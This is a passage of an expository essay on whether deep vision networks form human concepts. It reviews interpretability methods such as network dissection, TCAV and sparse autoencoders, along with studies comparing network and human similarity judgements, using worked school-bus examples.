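Researchers can test a proxy for "school bus" against how people use that concept, but they have no such standard when the proxy stands for a property unknown to people, such as a pixel pattern that nobody recognises. Predictive success can't replace that standard, because an artefact can also predict well. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs using such patterns. But the network outputs only a probability for each label, so the result doesn't show that it could draw further conclusions from the patterns or combine them into a new idea.

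## Looking for human concepts inside a network

Two classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons, so researchers also examine the activations between the pixels and the final scores. They might find a unit that becomes active whenever a photograph shows a wheel. Whether the network represents the concept of a wheel depends on what one requires of such a unit.

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The first is *coactivation*, which means that the part is active when the concept applies. The second is *functional role*, which means that removing or changing the part takes away or changes what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. For example, a unit that represents wheels should respond to pictures of wheels, and switching it off should make the network worse at recognising things by their wheels. The part can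 also be a group of units or a direction in the space of activations.

A unit may respond to wheels even though later layers ignore it. Switching off a unit that doesn't respond to wheels may still ruin the recognition of wheels, if it ruins everything else too. Even if a unit responds to wheels and the network uses it to recognize them, the network may not represent what wheels are for. Boge's term "functional concept proxy" would fit such a unit.

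### Pictures that excite a unit

Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2017, searches for the picture that activates a chosen unit most strongly. It works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. Start with a random picture.
2. Compute how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel value grew slightly.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
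4. Repeat this many times and look at the result.

On its own, the procedure can produce patterns much like adversarial examples, as Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. If the result looks like wheels, they call the unit a wheel detector. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks build a car detector out of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

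The picture depends heavily on the starting point and the constraints. Freiesleben shows three pictures for the same unit, in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Olah and colleagues call such units *polysemantic* because they respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure that the unit means anything, since people who look for familiar objects in strange pictures tend to find them.

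Feature visualisation is a good source of guesses about what a unit detects, but it tests neither condition properly. Coactivation concerns ordinary photographs of wheels, while feature visualisation produces an extreme image unlike any real photograph. It also doesn't show how the predictions would change if the unit were removed.

### Comparing a unit with labelled regions

Network dissection measures coactivation on ordinary pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection in which labels mark the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects. For every unit, they recorded the activation at each position in each picture and marked the positions with the top 0.5% of activations. They then compared this active region with the region labelled for a concept:

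overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

The areas are totals over many pictures. The overlap is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never meet. Each unit gets the name of the concept it overlaps most, and it counts as a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low. He adds that the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.30, that few units pass even 0.04, and that up to 37 units in one network match "airplane".

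Suppose school buses cover 0.5% of the total picture area, and a unit is active on 0.5% of it too. If the unit's activity were unrelated to buses, its overlap score would be about 0.0025. At a score of 0.04, about 8% of the active region lies on school buses, which is about 15 times what chance would produce, but the other 92% lies elsewhere. At 0.30, the share on buses is 46%. A difference in size also limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the area, a unit that is active on 0.5% can't score above 0.10, even if every active position lies on the concept. Freiesleben is right that 0.04 is far from a match, but for large objects a low score can also mean that the unit responds to one part of them.

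He also writes, not quite fairly, that the threshold comes without further explanation. Bau and colleagues state that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, but not to claim that a particular unit represents airplanes.

In another check, human raters looked at the image regions that most activated each unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the names from network dissection and 91% of the names that people had written. Some of network dissection's errors occur because it chooses names from a fixed list of concepts. For example, it named one unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as responding to horizontal lines.

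Any unit has a best match on a long list of concepts, so the matches could be luck. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. They chose the mixtures so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do, but a network could sort pictures equally well without these matches.

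The clearest example of coactivation comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which examined a VGG-16 trained without object labels to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. One unit had an overlap of only 0.09 with airplanes, yet a simple cut-off on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So a unit with low overlap can distinguish an object fairly reliably. It would still be a poor airplane detector by itself, because only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes. If it made both kinds of error equally often, only about one in 85 of the photographs it picked out would show an airplane.

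### What happens when researchers remove units

Freiesleben's main objection to network dissection is that it shows which units activate alongside a concept but doesn't test what those units do in the network. He cites *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time. As he reads the results, removing a unit reduced performance on a class by around 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

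Zhou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, and their text does not state an 8% average. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises places, its accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

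Removing more units destroys nearly all of a network's ability to recognize a scene. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most important for a given scene from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier. They then tested whether the network could tell that scene from others, a yes-or-no task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. For ski resorts, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, although accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. Across the 365 scenes, accuracy after removal averaged 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Freiesleben's step from one unit to 37 therefore looks doubtful, because units can compensate for each other's loss until most of them are gone.

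This does not fully answer him. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units because they mattered to the scene, so it is no surprise that removing them hurt performance. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which suggests that they play the right kind of role. A direct test would remove all the units that match "snow" and check whether this harms only the predictions that depend on snow. Zhou and colleagues come closer to this test. In 39% of cases, a simple classifier correctly predicted which of 365 classes removing a unit would hurt most, using only the unit's overlap with each concept.

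The best evidence for both conditions together comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues chose units in this network by how well they matched a concept. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree area. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Switching on 20 door units added doors of a fitting size and style to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. Nearly half of the tree area remained after the first change, so the network did not rely on those 20 units alone to draw trees. The result also doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. Freiesleben himself expects more of generative models, because producing a picture requires a richer set of concepts than labelling one.

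Adversarial examples show a weakness in the classifier's units. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the classifier called it a bedroom, the activity of the snow and tree units fell, and the bed and sofa units became active where there were no beds or sofas. These units clearly affect the classifier's answer, but the "bed" unit tracks beds only when nobody has altered the pixels to fool the classifier.

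### Directions instead of units

A network may spread a concept over many units. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, therefore looks for a direction in the activations of a whole layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate it with stripes and zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
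3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*.

If *f(x)* stands for the activations that picture *x* produces and *h* for the calculation that turns them into the zebra score, the sensitivity in step 4 is

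S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists the slope of the score for each unit. In a layer of two units with *v* = (0.6, 0.8), a photograph with slopes (2, 1) has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. For slopes of (1, −2), it is −1.0. The TCAV score summarises a class:

TCAV score = photographs in the class with S(x) > 0 / all photographs in the class

If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

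TCAV partly addresses both conditions. If the vector also separates striped from unstriped pictures that were not used to find it, there is coactivation along a direction. The sensitivity concerns functional role, but it measures the effect of a tiny change along the vector rather than the effect of removing it. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises the network's zebra output by a negligible amount for every zebra picture gets a perfect 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the effect instead. Because somebody has to supply the examples, TCAV can only look for concepts that people already have.

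### If every example bus is yellow

Suppose someone wants to find the vector for "school bus" and collects photographs of school buses that all happen to be yellow. In a simplified layer, one unit measures yellow on a scale from 0 to 3, and another outputs 1 for a bus outline and 0 otherwise. Every bus photograph produces the activations (3, 1). Assume the random pictures produce (0, 0).

A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two groups finds the direction from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which is (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to length 1. It classifies a picture as a school bus if its position along this direction is above 1.58. A yellow taxi, with activations (3, 0), reaches 2.85 and is classified as a school bus. A white school bus, with activations (0, 1), reaches only 0.32 and is not. The vector labelled "school bus" therefore mostly represents yellow. If a network relied on colour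 to recognise taxis, TCAV results would indicate that the concept of a school bus mattered for recognising them.

Adding white school buses to the examples and yellow taxis to the counterexamples would reveal the mistake. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, the classifier has to separate (3, 1) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (3, 0). Yellow is now equally common on both sides, so the new vector is (0, 1), which does not depend on colour. But this vector stands for any bus. Adding white city buses to the counterexamples would show this, but the two units could not distinguish them from white school buses, because both produce (0, 1). The layer would need a unit that responds to something else, such as the stop arm.

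| Added picture | Where it goes | What the vector can then no longer stand for |
|---|---|---|
| White school bus | Examples | Yellow |
| Yellow taxi | Counterexamples | Yellow |
| White city bus | Counterexamples | Bus outline |
| School bus in a garage | Examples | Large vehicle on a road |

Highlighting can also help rule out a wrong concept. The instructions in a user study for *FaCT* (2025) show a set of pictures that at first seem to share the concept "black". But the highlighted region leaves out some of the black area, so the concept can't be "black". Similarly, a highlight that covered a yellow bus but not the yellow taxi beside it would count against "yellow".

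Räz makes a general argument from this kind of problem. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal. Examples supply only part of the extension, and many meanings fit the same examples. He suggests that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network dissection has the same problem, and its fixed list of concepts makes the problem worse, because the best match may be wrong if the right concept isn't on the list. Feature visualisation only replaces a set of pictures with one or a few, which somebody still has to interpret.

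No set of pictures can fully separate "school bus" from "looks like a school bus". A school bus converted into a camper may look the same from the street as it did before, and photographs taken from there wouldn't show the change.

Räz argues that the methods cannot reliably identify a network's concepts, but he does not conclude that networks have none. If a network uses something like "airplane" to recognise both hangars and airfields, he takes this as evidence that it has learned a semantic relation between concepts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), he recommends applying several methods to the same network, since agreement between imperfect but independent methods should raise our confidence. That helps only if the methods don't share a mistake, and all of them could confuse the colour yellow with the concept of a school bus if they used the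 same photographs. His other suggestion, using synthetic pictures, handles this case better because a computer can draw the same bus in any colour.

### Sparse autoencoders and newer models

TCAV requires someone to name a concept in advance, and single units are often polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders avoid both difficulties by searching for directions automatically. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, in this case the activations of another network. The sparse kind has a large dictionary of directions, but may use only a few at a time. If *h* is the activation vector, the autoencoder approximates it as

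ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, and the *z* multiplying it is its strength, which is zero for most directions. Training adjusts the directions to keep the squared distance between *h* and ĥ small. For a photograph patch showing part of a school bus, the sum might be 3 times a "yellow" direction plus 2 times a "wheel" direction.

The directions this procedure finds need not mean anything to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026), who discuss language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that people or other models add the names afterwards by looking for what the strongest examples have in common. A name can predict when a direction is active even if it describes only something that usually accompanies what the direction represents. For example, a direction named "school bus" may again stand for yellow. Šekrst and Geld regard intervention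 as the better test, which means changing the direction and checking whether the output changes as the name implies. This amounts to Freiesleben's condition of functional role.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels, and the other four are general-purpose models trained without them: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. For all but the smallest transformer, the dictionary had 7,680 directions, up to 38 of which could be active for each image patch. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three directions that contributed most to a model's prediction. They estimated these contributions from slopes and did not test them by removing directions, so their evidence on functional role is indirect.

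The analysis covers 377 people. They saw pictures that strongly activated a direction, with the active regions highlighted, and then clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. Others described in their own words what the direction stood for. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

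| Model | Finding the location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, smaller | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Trained on labels, same size as those below | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four general models did worse than the label-trained model of the same size, although they classify ImageNet photographs more accurately. People felt most confident about DINOv2's directions but located and described them least consistently. Directions were easier to interpret when they were active in a small, well-defined region. DINOv3, whose training promotes such local features, did better than DINOv2.

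More capable vision models are therefore not necessarily easier to interpret. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for nine models in 2023, by showing people example pictures for a unit and asking which of two other pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in that kind of test. When the example pictures carried almost no information, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, presumably by ruling out the wrong picture. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two networks.

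The newer study found no significant correlation between accuracy and interpretability, but it tested only six models and could easily have missed one. The estimated correlations for classification and segmentation were negative. All the test photographs came from ImageNet, which may favour models that learned from class labels. Colin and colleagues suggest that the general models may have developed useful features that people can't easily understand. Another possibility is that some of the models' features describe a whole scene, such as a street at school closing time, which a person could understand but would find hard to click on.

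### Building human concepts into the network

Engineers can force a network to use human concepts instead of searching for them after training. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed *concept bottleneck models* in 2020. One part of such a model scores the picture on several properties that people have named, such as "yellow", "bus outline" and "stop arm". Another part computes the label from these scores alone. Freiesleben notes that this requires training pictures with labels for every property, which usually don't exist.

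The design guarantees that the scores have a functional role, since no other information reaches the final label. Changing the "stop arm" score from 0 to 1 can change the probability of "school bus". Coactivation is less certain, because the property scores also come from training on labelled photographs. The network may therefore use a shortcut to score the property instead of to choose the label. In the invented collection of 1,000 vehicles, a stop arm was visible on 300 of the school buses. If it was equally common on yellow and white ones, a "stop arm" score that actually detected yellow vehicles with a bus outline would be correct for 80% of the pictures.

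Information can also leak through the bottleneck when a concept's score carries information about something else. For example, the "yellow" score might be 0.99 for yellow school buses and 0.80 for taxis. Both values correctly indicate a yellow vehicle, but the second part of the model can use a cut-off of 0.90 to tell buses from taxis, even though the difference between the scores has nothing to do with colour. If both parts are trained together, training reinforces such a difference whenever it helps predict the label. An engineer reading the scores would then think the label was based on colour when it was actually based on shape.

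Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops information from leaking this way. But if the named properties aren't enough to determine the label, the model loses accuracy, and joint training may lead it to score a property wrongly instead, for example by marking taxis as "not yellow". The model would gain less from leaking if the list of properties were complete, but school buses have no agreed definition on which to base such a list.

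### The dispute over what networks form by themselves

Part of the evidence that ordinary networks form human concepts is that they develop object detectors without being given object labels, and that removing units or switching them on has specific effects. Engineers also routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental features of one dataset. Olah and colleagues go further and suggest that any network must develop a common set of concepts to perform certain tasks.

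Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call it a misconception that networks learn human concepts by accident. They point out that simple classification does not require abstract concepts, because a network can succeed by using shortcuts. Some training methods also discourage a network from storing a concept in one place. *Dropout*, for instance, switches off random units during training, which penalises a network for relying on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that dropout in a layer greatly reduces the damage from removing a single unit there. Freiesleben and König add that removing a unit that supposedly represents wings hardly affects how a network classifies birds.

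Much of this concerns single units, where the sceptics have the better case. If a network spreads its information about wings over 20 units, removing one should make little difference. That is no evidence that the network lacks the concept, because Freiesleben's own definition allows a combination of units to represent it. He accepts that networks probably learn both human concepts and others, and suspects that more of the useful ones are foreign to people than familiar. His disagreement with Olah and colleagues is therefore mainly about what share of the concepts are human. None of the methods here measures that share, because TCAV and network dissection can find only concepts that someone has listed.

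Freiesleben and König also argue that people share concepts partly because they need to talk to each other, whereas training doesn't require a network to communicate. CLIP and SigLIP are a partial exception, since they learned to match pictures with human-written text. Yet in the comparison by Colin and colleagues, people found the features of both models harder to locate and describe than those of the equally large model trained only on class labels.

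## Whether networks group objects as people do

Someone who knows what a school bus is also knows how it relates to other things. It resembles fire engines and delivery vans because they are all large vehicles, and it is associated with schools and children because of its purpose. These relations shape what people expect. A person who learns that city buses must pass a yearly inspection will probably expect the same of school buses, but not of yellow raincoats. Researchers can therefore look for part of a human concept in a network by checking whether the network and people treat the same objects as similar, without labeling any of the network's units or directions. They call the degree of agreement *representational alignment*. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) offers a common framework for studying it, which treats a person and a network as two systems that respond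 to the same objects.

### Three pictures at a time

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection that Martin Hebart and colleagues published in 2019. It covers 1,854 kinds of object that have a concrete English name and are easy to identify in a photograph. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three of these objects and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for "cat, dog, candelabra" but not for "knife, table, candelabra". People don't rate similarity on a scale, so differences in how they would use one don't matter. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports a total of 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people.

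A network can do the task without extra training. It turns each picture into a list of activations, and the similarity s(i, j) of pictures i and j is the sum of the products of their activations. The probability that the third picture, k, is the odd one out is then

p(k) = e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k))

So k is likely to be the odd one out if the other two are very similar. For example, a network could represent a yellow school bus, a black taxi and a banana with only two numbers each, one for how yellow the object is and one for how much it looks like a vehicle. The table compares a network that gives more weight to colour with one that gives more weight to kind.

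| | Colour-driven | Kind-driven |
|---|---|---|
| School bus (yellow, vehicle) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Taxi | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Banana | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Similarity of bus and taxi | 1 | 4 |
| Similarity of bus and banana | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity of taxi and banana | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that the taxi is the odd one out | 93.6% | 4.7% |
| Probability that the banana is the odd one out | 4.7% | 93.6% |
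| Probability that the bus is the odd one out | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Researchers usually report how often a network's choice matches a person's. Guessing would match a third of the time, and no predictor could match every time, because people disagree with each other. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate a maximum accuracy of about 67%, which a predictor would reach by always choosing the most popular answer.

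### What brings networks closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared a wide range of networks and found almost no relationship between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how closely its grouping of objects matched people's (the correlation was 0.099). Networks of different designs trained with the same loss agreed with people to a similar degree, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Changing the loss made a substantial difference, even when the design stayed the same.

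Training data also affected how well models agreed with people. The best were models trained on pictures with text and a classifier trained on a much larger collection than ImageNet. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to each model's activations, these models scored 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Scores hardly differed among the image-text models, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap.

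Overall scores hide differences between kinds of object. The networks captured food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects associated with royalty. For vehicles, the image-text models were among the worst before the fitting. The best were ImageNet networks trained with a modified loss. A model that agrees well with people overall may therefore not be the best for school buses.

It is not settled why the loss matters so much, but ordinary cross-entropy does not reward a network for placing school buses nearer to fire engines than to bananas. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested training that rewards only broad distinctions. They took an existing model's representations of the ImageNet photographs, such as CLIP's, and found the direction in which these varied most. They split the photographs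 at the midpoint of that direction, then did the same with the next directions, so that three splits, for example, give eight groups. They then trained new networks to sort photographs into these groups instead of the 1,000 classes.

Networks trained on only eight groups agreed with people's similarity judgements substantially better than a network of the same design trained on all 1,000 classes. The best of the coarsely trained networks also beat every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The comparison measured agreement as the correlation between a network's table of similarities and people's, rather than as odd-one-out accuracy.

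The groups came from models that had already learned a lot about pictures, which could explain part of the result, but hand-made groups and broad WordNet categories led to similar trends. A more serious limit is that three objects drawn at random from 1,854 kinds will rarely include two closely related ones, so the comparison probably depends mostly on broad distinctions. If school buses and fire engines are in the same one of eight groups, training doesn't reward a network for telling them apart. The network could then score very well on similarity without being able to distinguish the two.

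Language also carries a good deal of information about how people group things. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations in models trained only on text predict human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), Sanders, Dickson and colleagues asked models that handle both text and pictures to rate the visual similarity of 360 rocks, two at a time. They used the 64,620 ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. After rotation and rescaling, positions in GPT-4o's space correlated on average at about 0.75 with those in a space based on human ratings.

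Sanders and colleagues found that an exemplar model predicted how people classify rocks more accurately when it used positions from the GPT-4o and Llama 4 spaces than when it used positions from the space based on human ratings. This may be because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisier.

### When the wrong model fits best

Fitting a transformation before the comparison can make very different networks look alike. In the example with the bus, the taxi and the banana, halving every "yellow" value and doubling every "vehicle" value makes the colour-driven network's numbers identical to the kind-driven network's, so the colour-driven network now chooses the banana instead of the taxi.

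It is reasonable to allow such changes because the information about vehicles was in the network all along, and two people can also weigh the same properties differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their fitted models only on objects that they had not used for the fitting, so the models could not succeed by memorising answers. But the improved score shows what information the network contains, not how much weight the network itself gives it. The fitting also has a lot of freedom, since the transformation for a layer with 1,000 units has a million adjustable numbers.

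Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, checked whether the fitted scores identify the right model when the right answer is known:

1. They fitted 20 networks to the human answers in THINGS.
2. They chose one of the fitted networks and used it to generate artificial answers, with about as much disagreement as among people.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to these artificial answers from scratch.
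4. They checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted them best.

Random choice would pick the right network 5% of the time. The procedure did far better, but its accuracy stayed below 80% even with millions of artificial answers. The mistakes were systematic, since some networks tended to be picked for answers that came from other networks. Avitan and Golan trace this mainly to how much the transformation changes a network's pattern of similarities and how many dimensions the transformed network effectively uses.

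In these simulations the true source was always among the candidates. In a real experiment the source is people, and no candidate works exactly as they do, so there is even less reason to trust the top-scoring network. This weakens claims that any one network is the most human, especially when the leading scores are within a point or two of each other. It does not undermine the finding that loss and training data matter more than size, because Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same pattern before any fitting.

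### The same choice for different reasons

Even without fitting, a correct choice doesn't show why the network made it. If the taxi in the example is yellow, the colour-driven network gives it the same numbers as the bus, (2, 1), and picks the banana as the odd one out with a probability of 58%. The kind-driven network also picks the banana, so this triplet would count as agreement for both networks.

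Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind such choices. They used 4.7 million human answers and 20 million choices by VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. For each set, they searched for a small number of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that would predict the choices. Each object had a value of zero or higher on every dimension. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

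Two experts judged whether each dimension concerned meaning, appearance or both, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning. The network had many more that concerned appearance or both, which fits the tendency of such classifiers to follow texture when it conflicts with shape. The other networks in the study also leaned towards appearance, though CLIP did so less.

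The overall patterns of similarities for people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, and the best-matching pair of dimensions reached 0.80. But dimensions that seemed to mean the same thing often covered different things. The network's "animal" dimension had low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and wire mesh. To see which dimensions mattered for a choice, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how the probabilities changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same object based on different dimensions.

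The result also shows that methods for looking inside a network can miss differences from human concepts. When Mahner and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of pictures, or generated pictures with a high value on one dimension, the network's dimensions looked coherent and human. Only a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network grouped cages with animals. That grouping would still help the network recognize animals in most zoo photographs, much as yellow helps it recognize most school buses.

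A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. They also asked people what the pictures that scored highest on each dimension had in common. People could make no sense of 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80% concerned a kind of object or some other shared meaning, alone or together with appearance. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

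The models' design, loss function, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which models had more shared dimensions. Something about photographs of objects may lead very different networks to some of the same groupings, and people to similar ones. But on average, the dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as the shared ones did.

Agreement on broad groupings may be useful in itself to someone who wants to understand a network. Colin and colleagues compared six vision models and found that those that agreed better with people about broad similarities also had directions that people found easier to interpret. They found no significant relationship between interpretability and attending to the same parts of a picture as people did. Both results are uncertain because the comparison included only six models.

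### Training a network on human judgements

If a network groups objects differently from people, researchers can train it on people's similarity judgements. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* reports that a simple version of this training can bring a network into closer agreement with people but make its representations less useful for other tasks. To avoid this, the paper's method changes the broad pattern of similarities while preserving the fine one, so that the network would move dogs away from furniture without losing the differences between breeds.

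Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended this idea to many more pictures. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work when *Nature* published it. Even millions of human answers about 1,854 objects cover only a tiny share of the possible triplets, so the method, called AligNet, uses a "teacher" to produce more:

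1. Fit a transformation to SigLIP, an image-text model, so that it predicts people's choices in THINGS and also how divided people are.
2. Use this teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into broad clusters.
3. Form triplets of two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probability for each possible choice.
4. Train other networks to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

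The loss for a triplet is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the three possible choices, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the network's. Suppose the teacher gives the banana 80%, the black taxi 15% and the school bus 5%. The loss is then 2.05 for the colour-driven network and 0.10 for the kind-driven one. The kind-driven network's loss is above zero because it gives the banana 93.6%, more than the teacher does.

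To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three objects came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases, so the worst network was barely better than guessing. After the training, the networks matched the majority in 66% to 69% of cases. Within a single category, the range narrowed from 46–63% to 59–63%. At the boundaries between categories, networks trained on labels or to match images with captions already scored between 82% and 94%, so most had little to gain. Ordinary training therefore seems to teach networks to separate categories, but not how the categories relate to each other.

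On broad categories, the trained networks matched the majority answer more often than one person matched the majority of the others, which happened in 62% of cases. This does not make the networks better judges of similarity than people, because the majority answer was the standard and a network trained to predict typical answers has none of an individual's peculiar preferences.

The training also made the networks' uncertainty match people's hesitation more closely. On broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The training also changed which objects the networks represented as similar. One vision transformer had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after the training it placed them close to other animals.

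The training also affected ordinary classification. When the networks had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, it improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also helped when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, as when a network learns "vehicle" from some kinds of vehicle and is tested on others. On a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are some of the best evidence that learning which objects people consider similar is useful for more than imitating people. A network that groups lizards with other animals is better prepared to apply "animal" to a new case.

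Models that combine pictures and language do not automatically group objects as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which performed about the same as the better of the original vision networks or slightly above them, but clearly worse than the networks trained on human-like judgements. Newer Gemini models have since been released, and the result may not hold for them.

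Agreement with people on one task need not carry over to another. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people learn which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 objects, based on a hidden rule about one property, such as how metallic the object was. In a second task, 82 people learned which objects earned more points. The researchers then used the representations of 86 models to predict people's choices as they learned. CLIP models predicted the choices best. Three sets of models trained to be more human-like did no better, on the whole, than their ordinary counterparts, although two of the three training methods did, on average, improve accuracy on the tasks themselves. The study came before AligNet, so it does not fully test that method.

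### Similarity changes with the context

These comparisons mostly assume that two objects have one fixed degree of similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected this assumption in 1977, citing evidence that people's judgements depend on context and on which object is compared to which. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a model that gives each object a fixed position can still predict people's responses well if the weight of each dimension changes with the situation. For example, people might give more weight to the colour of the bus and the banana when a lemon is shown beside them. If the weight of "yellow" in the kind-driven network's similarities quadruples and the weight of "vehicle" falls to a quarter, the black taxi becomes the odd one out.

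Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, built a model that takes context into account when judging similarity. A small added network uses a context picture to adjust how much each direction in the representation counts. In one example, the task was to pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. People who saw the three beside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, as did the model with context. Across the tests, using context improved accuracy by up to 15%, and it also helped networks that had already gone through AligNet's training. So part of the disagreement between networks and people may come from assuming that similarity is fixed, rather than from what the networks have learned.

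### From similar groupings to shared concepts

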